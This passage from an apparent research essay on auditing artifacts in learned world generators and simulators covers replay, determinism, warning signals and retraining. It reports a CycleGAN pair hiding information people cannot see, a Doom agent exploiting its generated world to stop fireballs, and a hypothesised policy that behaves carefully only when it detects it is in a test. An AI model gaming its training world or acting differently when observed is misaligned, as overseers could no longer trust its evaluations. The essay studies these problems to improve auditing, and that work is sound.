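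A Genie 4 scene stays consistent for two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. The earlier Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. At that rate, two minutes is 2,880 steps, one per frame. Suppose, for illustration, that each frame has a 0.1% chance of breaking the scene, for instance by making a cup vanish. If breaks are independent, the chance of at least one in two minutes is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 94%.

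This result depends heavily on broken frames being independent, which is unlikely. If the same number of broken frames came in bursts of 24, only about 11% of two-minute runs would contain any. Bursts are plausible because a broken frame becomes part of the history that the network continues, so a structure that appears from nowhere in one frame is part of the scene in the next.

The lemma covers only the worst case, and it treats any difference as a complete break. A generator that draws everything one shade too dark has an ε of 1, although the shade may not matter to the agent. The useful ε measures only errors in the features of the scene that affect reward and later events, and it must hold in whatever states the policy reaches during training. The same bound applies to a hand-built simulator, but there the same code computes every step, and no step has to build on an earlier guess.

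### Invisible, plausible or rare

People call an artifact subtle when it is invisible to the human eye, when it is visible but looks right, or when it rarely occurs. Each of these requires a different kind of search.

A well-known example of an invisible signal comes from image translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a pair of networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair for producing realistic maps and for recovering the original photograph x, by penalising the difference between x and G(F(x)). A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so exact recovery should have been impossible. Yet the pair restored even a pattern of black dots on a white roof that appeared as plain grey on the map.

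The first network had encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding random noise of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels to the map, or saving it as a JPEG, ruined the recovered photograph. Smoother noise did little harm. When the researchers painted a tree onto a field in the photograph, the map changed far beyond the tree. Adding the same change to another map did not reliably produce a tree, so deciphering the pattern for one tree would not have shown someone what to look for in other maps.

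CycleGAN does not make training worlds, and its hidden signal arose because training rewarded its networks for passing detail to each other. A world generator may not be trained with a similar reward. But the experiment shows that networks can write and read image detail that people cannot see, so watching rollouts is not enough to rule out a cue.

Some invisible signals are deliberate. Google DeepMind puts SynthID, a watermark that people cannot perceive, into all video and audio from Genie 4. The watermark is an artifact because the intended world does not contain it. If it is the same in every frame, it is present whether the agent is about to succeed or fail, so within that world it carries no information about reward and cannot help the agent choose which parcel to pick. If the pattern varied with the content of the picture, it might carry such information.

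A constant mark could still tell an agent that a world is generated. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. If developers train a robot's policy in both generated and real kitchens but penalise breakages only in the real ones, the policy could learn to be careful only when the mark is absent. If they instead penalise breakages only in the generated kitchens, the policy could learn to be careful only when the mark is present, and good behaviour in a generated test would be weak evidence of good behaviour in real kitchens. This assumes that the policy's network can detect the mark in the images it receives. Developers who own the generator could presumably train on unmarked frames, although the agent might still recognise a generated world by its drifting details.

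Other artifacts are visible but plausible. A maze with the wrong walls still looks like a maze, and a gripper that closes by itself looks like one the agent closed. An auditor can notice these errors only by comparing the picture with the true layout or the action log. Even that may not be enough when the error is in how often something happens. If one parcel in ten should slip but only one in fifty does, each rollout looks fine, and only a count over many rollouts shows the difference. The MuJoCo walker's limp was subtle in the same way.

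If a rare artifact occurs in a fraction p of rollouts, an auditor must watch about 3/p independent rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an artifact that occurs in one rollout in 10,000, that is 30,000 rollouts, or 1,000 hours of video if each rollout lasts two minutes. Hand-built simulators also have rare artifacts, such as box surfing, but an auditor can read the simulator's code as well as watch rollouts. An auditor of a learned generator has to rely on sampling, so they need a way to choose where to sample first.

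### Warning signs where data is thin

Hansen and Wang argue that a generator hallucinates mostly where its training data is sparse, which is the main reply to the view that its artifacts could be anywhere. In their account, the generator is accurate where the data contains many similar situations and actions, and fills the gap with something plausible where it contains few. Maps of four of their tasks show the warning signs of hallucination clustering at the edges of the region the recorded agents had visited. Hansen and Wang also reduced errors by rebalancing the data and collecting more, which supports their explanation.

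They derive three warning signals from the generator itself. None requires extra training or anybody to label errors:

- **Round-trip residual.** The decoder draws the predicted code ẑ and the encoder compresses the drawing again. The signal is the distance ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, which is large if the picture is unlike those that the two networks can handle.
- **Flow instability.** The generator removes noise in several passes, each of which implies a guess at the clean result. The signal is how much that guess still moves during the later passes.
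- **Variance between seeds.** The generator predicts the same next frame several times from different noise. The signal is how far the predictions differ.

All three signals rise when a lot is happening on screen, even if the generator is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task. They then compared the signals with the actual error on 9,000 short held-out sequences drawn from all 200 training tasks. The rank correlation between each signal and rollout quality was about −0.80, so higher signals went with worse rollouts.

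They also tested how well each measure separates tasks with a given failure from tasks without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Ignored actions | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest known examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
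| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three signals do well, but plain motion scores 0.927 for scene divergence, in the middle of their range, so an auditor who inspected the busiest tasks would find the divergent ones about as reliably as one who used the signals. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions. The two measures closest to coverage do worse than the signals on both failures, and the number of frames is barely better than guessing. The coverage explanation could still be right, since a task can have many frames that all show the same few situations, but counting hours of data cannot replace measuring the generator's behaviour.

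The correlation of 0.80 also comes from pooling many tasks, some much harder than others. Part of it may reflect differences between tasks, so the signals could be less helpful to an auditor looking for the bad moments within a single task.

The signals may miss some artifacts. Two of the signals measure whether the generator's predictions are unsettled, so they should stay low when the generator makes the same mistake every time. For example, if the training data shows success too often, the generator will show it too often from every seed. The third signal, the round-trip residual, could in principle miss a familiar-looking maze in the wrong place, because the encoder and decoder handle familiar mazes well. In practice, the residual was high on the ten unseen tasks, averaging 3.9, and fell to about 1.0 after the researchers retrained the generator with recordings of people playing those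 tasks.

Even so, for artifacts caused by thin data, a generator gives an auditor a ranked list of places to look. Hand-built simulators provide nothing comparable. Nothing in MuJoCo's output marked box surfing as doubtful, and people reading the hide-and-seek code had no such list to guide them.

It is not known whether the list is equally good for larger systems. Hansen and Wang studied one generator of 350 million weights on simulated control tasks, and they leave open whether the results carry over to models with billions of weights, or to recordings from real robots, where sensors are noisy and cameras miss part of the scene. To repeat their test for a generator of kitchens, somebody would have to film real kitchens from the same starting points while a robot carried out the same actions.

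## What must be held fixed to see an artifact again

In practice, whether an auditor can reproduce an artifact depends on how much of the original run was recorded and how tightly the machine that repeats it is controlled. Advocates of hand-built simulators argue instead that an auditor can reproduce an artifact in written code but not in a learned generator.

A hand-built simulator computes s′ = f(s, a, z), where z is the seed. The noise in a learned generator usually comes from a seeded program too, so the generator is also a function,

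o′ = G_θ(h, a, c, z),

of the history h, the action a, the prompt c and the seed z, with weights θ. Neither formula mentions the computer, which can return slightly different results for the same inputs. The table lists what an auditor needs to keep. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights.

| | Hand-built simulator | Learned world generator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Version of the code, physics engine and libraries | Checkpoint, and version of the code that runs it |
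| Starting point | Full state, including the position in the random sequence | Recent frames, exactly as the network received them |
| Randomness | Seed of every random source | Noise seed and sampling settings |
| Behaviour | Every action and the step at which it arrived | The same |
| Instructions | Scenario parameters | Prompt and all later edits, with their timing |
| Numerics | Time step, processor type, load, order of parallel work | Precision, processor type, batch size |

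Replaying recorded actions is safer than running the agent again. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests web agents on ten hand-written sites in which the same state and action always lead to the same next page. The researchers could repeat the sites' behavior exactly, but could not guarantee that the agents OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers would act the same way again.

### Rounding and the order of additions

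Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In a less extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

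A program that does the same additions in the same order gets the same rounding error every time. But when a program splits its work among many processor cores, the order can depend on which core finishes first or on how the software divided the work that time. The resulting differences are tiny, but the simulated physics can magnify them.

### A T-junction simulated a thousand times

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested whether it gives the same result each time a scenario is run. They placed cars and pedestrians at a T-junction, gave each a fixed route with waypoints 10 centimetres apart, and set the physics time step to 0.05 seconds. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times. No self-driving software was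 involved, so nothing in the scenarios should have made the outcome differ between runs.

The researchers logged the position of every car and pedestrian each tenth of a second. They calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs at each moment, and reported the largest value. They set 1 centimetre as the limit for useful testing, because a much less precise test might confuse a near miss with a collision. They also ran other software alongside CARLA to keep the processor and graphics card up to 95% busy.

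| Scenario | Largest deviation overall | Largest deviation before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Under a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Under a billionth of a cm | Under a billionth of a cm |

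Runs differed most after collisions. After a car struck a pedestrian, its path varied visibly from run to run. About five seconds later, the second car's path began to vary too, although that car had not touched anything. Chance and colleagues advise engineers to end a test at the first collision. This is sensible for checking whether a car keeps to its lane, but less helpful for finding faults in the physics, many of which appear only in collisions.

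Without a collision, the cars stayed within the limit until the load rose above 75%. The researchers suspect that other programs competing for the processor change the order in which CARLA's parallel tasks run. Giving CARLA a higher priority made the runs at 75% load agree better, but they still differed. In an earlier study of the Unreal Engine, the group tried the engine's built-in options for more deterministic behaviour, and none helped significantly.

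The disagreement can also be rare enough to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed to within 10⁻¹³ centimetres, while the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, someone who repeated the run 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no disagreement.

These figures come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so they are weak evidence of how much today's driving simulators vary. They do show that written rules and a fixed time step do not guarantee a repeatable world. The websites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* repeat exactly because their makers designed them to, whereas game developers mostly care about speed.

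### Physics on graphics processors

Robot training has moved towards simulators that run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared seven of them in *GPUSimBench* (2026). In their test, a steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. They fixed the seeds, switched off all deliberate randomness, and ran 16 identical copies of the scene in each of ten runs.

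To compare two outcomes, they paired the cubes in one with the cubes in the other so that the total distance was as small as possible, then averaged the distances:

W = min_π (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′_π(i)‖,

where π is a way of pairing the n cubes. Two cubes that merely swap places therefore count as no difference.

| Simulator | Difference between copies in one run | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
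| Genesis | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MJX | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 cm | 0.00 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 cm | 1.39 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Madrona | 32.53 cm | 11.47 cm |

Madrona's numbers are large partly because of a separate fault, too little friction, which let its cubes slide far across the table. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies of the same scene ended up about two cube-widths apart, but every run reproduced the same set of outcomes. If an artifact appears in copy 7 of 16, an auditor should therefore rerun all 16 copies and look at copy 7 again, since running the scene alone may give a different result. The choice of physics engine does not reliably predict whether results will repeat, since MJX and MuJoCo Playground both use MuJoCo but only MJX gave the same outcome in every run.

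Reports about NVIDIA's Isaac simulators conflict. *Going into Orbit* (2024) could not confirm the repeatability described in the documentation for Orbit, Isaac Lab's forerunner. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that the older Isaac Gym may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed, because changing the simulation at runtime can alter the order of GPU operations. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer version on 16 copies of one short scene, so their result of zero may not hold for a training run with thousands of copies.

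Repeatability also has little to do with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built the same ramp in a laboratory and rolled the ball 16 times. ManiSkill came closest to the real cubes, with an error of 2.5 centimetres, even though its copies gave different results. Genesis repeated perfectly but was 4.8 centimetres off. Its repeatability lets an auditor replay a fault but does not make faults less likely.

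### Replaying a learned generator

If the checkpoint, history, actions, prompt and noise stay the same, a learned generator should produce the same frames again. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) came close to confirming this for LeWorldModel, a small learned world model that an agent uses to plan its way through two rooms. A second run of the evaluation reproduced the outcome of every episode exactly, though the test used a single seed and compared outcomes rather than every intermediate number.

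Most research on repeating the output of neural networks concerns large language models, which companies run for many customers at once. These models can answer the same question differently even when the program always picks the most likely next word, which involves no random numbers. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, a common explanation, is mostly not the cause. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical results down to the last bit, and the standard computation in a language model normally needs none of the operations that depend on which core finishes first.

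The main cause they identified is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user doesn't control the other requests, so the answer varies with how busy the server is.

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five language models by keeping one request fixed while changing the others in its batch. With ordinary batching, answers to the fixed request matched in only 52.59% of comparisons. They also found an exception to the account from Thinking Machines Lab. On one type of GPU, the default routine for a central step called attention produced different text from run to run even with a single request. At the 280th word or word fragment, one candidate's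 score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another candidate ahead and changed the rest of the answer. Switching that routine off made the runs identical.

Several remedies exist, at different prices:

- **Fixing the order of the sums.** Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that the batch size no longer affects the order of additions. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one task then took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such operations to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.
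- **Fixing the shape of the batch.** Qi and colleagues keep the batch size constant and pad each request to a set width. The protected request then gave identical output in every test, with a delay of under 1% compared with ordinary batching.
- **Keeping more digits.** *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that higher precision reduces the differences but cannot guarantee that they vanish.

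A seed does not replace any of these. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding controls the random choice among possible next words, while batch effects change the probabilities themselves. All the exact methods also require the same hardware and software. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an inspector could rerun a model once on such a fixed setup and check for exact equality, but that real services often mix several GPU types and programs. A customer may not know when the setup has changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests can give different results over time and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help customers track such changes.

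World generators run similar operations on the same kinds of GPU, so these problems and remedies probably apply to them too. A language model picks one word at each step, so a tiny difference can change the word. A video generator produces continuous values, so a rounding error may stay invisible for some time, but it still enters the history and can grow. A company that trains agents in its own generator can control the batch, and should rerun a suspicious rollout at the original batch size. A customer who rents a generator on a shared server usually can't control the batch.

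A learned generator therefore does not have to be random. With a recorded seed and a dedicated machine, it may well be easier to replay than a game engine running on a busy machine.

### A replayed artifact can still be unpredictable

Exact replay helps an auditor study one rollout, but says little about the next. Let x stand for everything in the table at the start of this section, and let A(x) be 1 if the rollout contains the artifact and 0 otherwise. An artifact is replayable if A(x) is 1 every time somebody runs x again. Its predictability is

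p(x) = Pr[A(x′) = 1],

where x′ is a close neighbour of x, for example the same rollout with a new seed or one slightly different action. The MuJoCo walker with unequal feet had a p of practically 1, since it slipped more easily on the right foot whatever else happened. Another artifact might replay perfectly and vanish as soon as the agent turns its wrist by a hair.

*PhysLDM* (2026) separates the two properties in a hand-built simulator of soft objects. The researchers simulated the same drop of a soft tennis racket five times on the same GPU, with byte-identical inputs. After the first step, the runs differed by at most 0.02 millimetres. They diverged quickly after the racket hit the ground, and the same point on it ended up as much as 442 millimetres apart in two runs.

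The researchers then replaced the rounding noise with a deliberate change, turning the racket by between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² radians before the drop. The final poses differed by about as much for the smallest angle as for the largest. The racket can come to rest in several ways, and almost any disturbance is enough to tip it from one into another. Perfectly repeatable arithmetic would let an auditor replay a particular drop, but a slightly different drop could still end in another pose.

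When the researchers ran 300 other scenes twice each, most differed less between runs, typically by 1 millimetre in the last frame. The difference exceeded 1% of the object's size in 23.7% of the scenes. In all of these, the two runs matched closely until the object touched the ground, much as the CARLA runs did until the cars crashed.

Editing a simulation can also change the random numbers it uses afterwards. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict events in a game world, reruns the game from saved turns with and without an edit. Only 13.0% of the compared turns were identical, partly for this reason. If an edit makes the program draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place, which may change something unrelated to the edit, such as the weather. Programmers can avoid this by giving each random process its own seed.

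Noise may be easier to hold fixed in a learned generator than in a hand-built simulator. A generator such as Dreamer 4 uses the same amount of noise for each frame, regardless of what happens in it. An auditor can therefore change one action and keep the noise for all later frames the same. Any later difference is then due to the action, apart from rounding error.

Some artifacts in learned generators are more predictable than others. *StrideWorld* (2026) sent generators along the same 240 routes under different seeds and recorded where movement through the scene stalled. For the generator EVOKE, 22 to 29 routes stalled under both seeds of a pair, compared with 10 to 12 expected by chance. Those numbers imply that about 50 routes stalled under each seed, and that roughly half of them stalled again under the other, when chance alone would give about a fifth. Most of the other generators with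 frequent stalls also tended to stall on the same routes when the seed changed.

Average scores can hide this kind of variation. In *EVEWorld* (2026), five complete sets of videos from the same checkpoint scored within 0.68 points of one another. *WorldWeave* (2026) also changed only the seed but measured individual events, such as whether an object disappears and comes back. Two of these measures varied by 28% and 16% of their averages. In one video, part of the sky turned dark, possibly because the generator used depth information as colour. An auditor who compared only overall scores would probably call such a generator stable and miss this artifact.

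Predictability also affects what an agent learns, because an exploit with a low p seldom earns reward. Ha and Schmidhuber tested this connection in their 2018 work on world models.

### Dodging fireballs in a generated Doom

In *Take Cover*, a task based on the video game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent must dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. For *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rollouts of a randomly acting agent and trained a generator on them. The generator compresses each frame into 64 numbers, then predicts the next 64 and whether the agent dies. They trained a very small policy, with 1,088 weights, entirely inside the generated game and then tested it in the real game.

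The generator does not predict a single future. It offers several possible continuations, each with a probability πₖ and a spread σₖ, and samples from them. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. In the form that Ha had used earlier for computer-generated sketches, it changes the probabilities to

πₖ(τ) = πₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/τ)

and multiplies each spread by √τ. At τ = 1, the generator samples as it learned to. Lower values favour the likeliest continuation, and higher values give the others more of a chance.

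Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and ran each policy in the real game 100 times. The number after ± is the spread between rollouts.

| Temperature | Score in the generated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
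| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the end of nearly every generated game, but in the real game it did no better than an agent pressing keys at random. A longer version of the paper explains that at this temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Suppose a monster holds its fire with probability 0.8 and shoots with probability 0.2. At τ = 0.10, the formula raises both numbers to the tenth power, which makes a shot about a million times less likely than no shot. The nearly deterministic game posed no danger, so the agent had nothing to learn. At τ = 1.15, the chance of a shot is 23%.

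In early experiments, an agent also found a real exploit: it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts and put out fireballs that had begun to form. The policy received the generator's internal memory as well as the picture, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the inside of a game engine. This probably made it easier to find movements that pushed the generator into states absent from its training data.

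Randomness makes such exploits less reliable. If an exploit needs 20 moves in a row, and each has the intended effect 99% of the time, the sequence works in 82% of attempts. If each move works only 90% of the time, the sequence works in 12% of attempts, and dodging fireballs may earn more reward. A policy trained at a higher temperature also has to cope with many versions of each situation. The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored 918 in the generated game and 1092 in the real one, which was easier.

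Too much randomness made the policies worse again. Generated fireballs can then swerve unpredictably, and the agent sometimes dies through bad luck, so a good decision and a poor one may earn the same reward. At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753. The spread also fell, from 556 to 139. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the resulting strategy as less risky, and someone who needed dependable behaviour might prefer it.

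The gap in scores between temperatures 0.10 and 1.15 is far too large to be luck, but the best temperature is less certain. The published spreads describe differences between rollouts, and the paper does not report how much retraining the policies would change the scores. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose the best temperature by testing in the real game, but developers who generate kitchens have no equally easy test.

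An auditor should keep the temperature unchanged and record the seed. Lowering the temperature also makes rollouts more alike, but it creates a different world, and in Doom no fireballs appeared. Developers can use a new seed for each training rollout and save it. The agent then cannot rely on getting the same random draws again, but the auditor can still replay any rollout. The same practice works for hand-built simulators with random lighting or friction, so both kinds of world can stay unpredictable during training and still be audited.

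### Prompts, scenes and earlier edits

An artifact may also depend on the generator's prompt. For example, describing the parcels in a warehouse differently could change how they fall.

Wording seems to matter, though not always by much. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) gave four video generators pairs of scenes involving the same physical property, which was visible in one scene and mentioned only in the prompt in the other. All four generators had lower average plausibility scores with the text-only version, by 0.13 to 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 4. However, plausibility fell in 40 pairs and rose in 26, and the overall drop could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

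*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) found a larger effect by deliberately rewriting prompts. It used a list of questions to check each generated video for physical mistakes, had a language model revise the prompt to address them, and then generated a new video. One round raised the average score by nearly 15%. Because the same questions were used to guide the revision and grade the result, some of the gain may be specific to that test. The generator's weights did not change, but an audit using the old prompt would have overstated the faults in videos made with the new one.

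An auditor comparing two wordings also needs to know how much the output varies when the wording stays the same. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) measured this for a language model that writes the rules of a small world as a program. The researchers sent the same request 50 times, and 36% of the programs matched the true world exactly. When they sent it 25 times with different seeds, 56% did. This gap of 20 percentage points appeared with no change in wording, and with so few attempts it may be due to chance.

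The starting picture can matter as much as the text. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) used the Unreal Engine to film objects that fall, collide or roll behind something. They changed one factor at a time, had video generators continue each scene, and measured how much the quality of the result changed, as a multiple of the typical change between seeds. The generators were especially sensitive to the scene and the camera's viewpoint. A new scene may be harder to continue, but moving the camera doesn't change the physical event. A generator that shows a cup falling correctly from the front may therefore get the same fall wrong when it is viewed from the side.

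The generators did better when they started from a short video instead of a single image. This fits the idea that history matters, since one image does not show how fast anything is moving. It also means an auditor has to save the history exactly, because ordinary video compression could remove faint detail that the network uses, just as JPEG compression removed the signal CycleGAN had hidden in a map. For a world such as Genie 4, which can drift after edits, the record must include each edit and the frame at which it took effect.

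Hand-built simulators have settings that interact too. In CARLA, a busy processor made the positions of cars vary between runs by more than the 1-centimetre limit but had no such effect on two pedestrians, and a collision between cars made the runs differ even at low load. Testing each factor alone would not have revealed this. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of settings, and ten settings with five values each give almost 9.8 million.

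A programmer can at least list those settings and look up which rules use them. If the friction code never uses a parcel's colour, there is no need to test friction for every colour. Nobody can make the same list for a prompt, because any word could affect any part of the picture, and two sentences that mean the same to a person may give the network quite different inputs.

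## What changes when a generator is retrained or a simulator is updated

Knowing which rules in a hand-built simulator use a setting helps a programmer predict what a repair will change. Repairing a learned generator is less predictable because training adjusts its weights together. After each repair, an auditor has to decide how many earlier findings still hold, which is much harder for a generator than for a simulator.

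### One edited line or another round of training

Suppose parcels slip too easily out of a robot's gripper. In a hand-built simulator, a programmer raises the friction value of the gripper's fingers, checks the code for anything else that uses that value, and reruns the regression tests. The results should change in runs where the gripper lifts a parcel, but if the simulator is deterministic, runs where it touches nothing should match the stored results exactly. If those runs differ, the edit affected something the programmer didn't intend to change.

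A learned generator has no friction value to raise. Its developers can add recordings of firm grips, give existing ones more weight, or change the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let ℓ(x; θ) be the loss on one recorded step x, which consists of a history, an action and the frame that followed. A training step on x changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇ℓ(x; θ), where η is a small number and ∇ℓ(x; θ) lists how strongly each weight affects the loss. The loss on another recorded step y then changes by about

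−η ∇ℓ(y; θ) · ∇ℓ(x; θ).

If the product of the two lists is positive, the generator also gets better at y, and if it is negative, the generator gets worse. For example, y might be a gripper turning a door handle. The network probably uses many of the same weights whenever fingers close around something, so the product is unlikely to be exactly zero, even though a person would see this as a separate task. After the repair, the fingers might hold parcels firmly but also stick to door handles.

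Developers can limit the side effects of retraining by mixing old recordings with the new ones. This protects only the situations in the old recordings, and even there the average loss can fall while the loss in a rare situation rises. Regression tests also become harder to write, because retraining slightly changes nearly every generated frame. Developers cannot check for identical frames, so they have to choose in advance what to measure, such as whether the fingers let go of a handle.

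### Equally accurate networks, different mistakes

Research on image classifiers gives good reason to expect that retrained networks will differ on kinds of input nobody has tested. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a network to label photographs from the ImageNet collection, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

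D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many sets of weights do equally well on the data and the usual test, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which set training produces. Average accuracy can also hide the differences between copies. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies' accuracy varied by only 0.2 points, but two copies gave different labels to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary photographs.

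A repair usually starts from an existing checkpoint, so another of their experiments is a closer comparison. They did 30 separate training runs from one checkpoint of a larger network, changing only the seed and how some weights were initialised. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet pictures. The shared starting point may have reduced disagreement, but the larger network also made fewer mistakes, which left fewer chances for the outputs to differ.

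Some artifacts should survive retraining. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that the data imposes on every network. For example, recordings that show too many successes would probably make any generator predict success too often, whatever its seed. Where recordings are scarce, the seed may matter much more. One of their medical examples fits this pattern. Two networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their seed gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from four types of camera in the training data. For a fifth type, which was not in that data, their probabilities differed markedly.

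Predictive churn is the share of individual predictions that change when a new model replaces an old one. If an update corrects a fraction q of all cases and breaks a fraction r, accuracy rises by q − r, and the published gain shows only this difference. A rise from 90% to 92% may mean that the update corrected 2% of cases and broke none, or that it corrected 10% and broke 8%.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) proposes keeping the old model and combining its predictions with the new model's. This would be awkward for a world generator, since a blend of two predicted frames might not match the world either model predicted. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) estimates expected churn from how much equally good models disagree. Developers could make a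 similar estimate for a generator by training it several times and comparing the results, but this would take several times the compute.

The closest measurements on generators come from Hansen and Wang, *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which all compared generators before and after further training or a change of data. None reports training the same generator several times with different seeds and checking whether a particular artifact came back. We can therefore still only infer from classifiers how often artifacts in generators change between retrainings.

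### What Hansen and Wang's repairs improved

For their first repair, Hansen and Wang continued training on the same recordings but drew equally from every task. In those recordings, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, while the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. On held-out recordings from all 200 tasks, the quality of the generated rollouts rose by 0.88 decibels on average, equivalent to about 18% less squared error. Most of the gain came from retraining the dynamics network. Some of it may come from training longer, because the comparison didn't include a model given the same extra training with the old sampling.

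The average gain would also be 0.88 decibels if 180 tasks improved by 1.2 decibels and 20 got worse by 2. A separate average for each task would be more informative, but it could still miss an artifact. In Pong, a ball of 16 pixels would cover 0.03% of the picture, so the score might barely change if the ball started or stopped jumping back into play.

For the second repair, Hansen and Wang used the round-trip residual, one of their warning signals, to decide what to record. The program tried possible actions in the generator and chose those with the highest residual to carry out in the real task. They collected 50 runs for each of 20 tasks, half of them new to the generator, and trained the generator further on these runs. For comparison, they repeated this with other kinds of recordings.

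A planning program then tested the generators. It used them to predict the results of many action sequences, carried out the most promising one for 16 steps, and planned again. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions scored 0.118 on the new tasks and 0.083 on the familiar ones. The rollout column compares generated frames with a frozen copy of the last real frame.

| Added recordings | Rollout quality, new tasks | Planning, new tasks | Planning, familiar tasks |
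|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Agent doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert agents | +2.8 dB | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| People playing | +3.9 dB | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 | 0.308 |

On the new tasks, the recordings chosen by the warning signal closed more than half of the gap between using no new recordings and using expert or human ones, even though the method needs no skilled player.

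A repair that improves a generator's images can make planning worse. Training on the recordings of an idle agent improved rollouts on the new tasks by 13 decibels but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.163. This may be because the planner also relied on learned reward predictions and on a policy that imitated recorded behaviour, and an idle agent provides poor examples for both.

On familiar tasks, the generator trained on all the recordings scored lower in planning than the one trained only on human recordings, although their rollouts were about equally accurate. The extra data may have hurt planning on these tasks, but each score comes from three attempts per task, so the difference could be due to chance.

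### Repairs between rounds of practice

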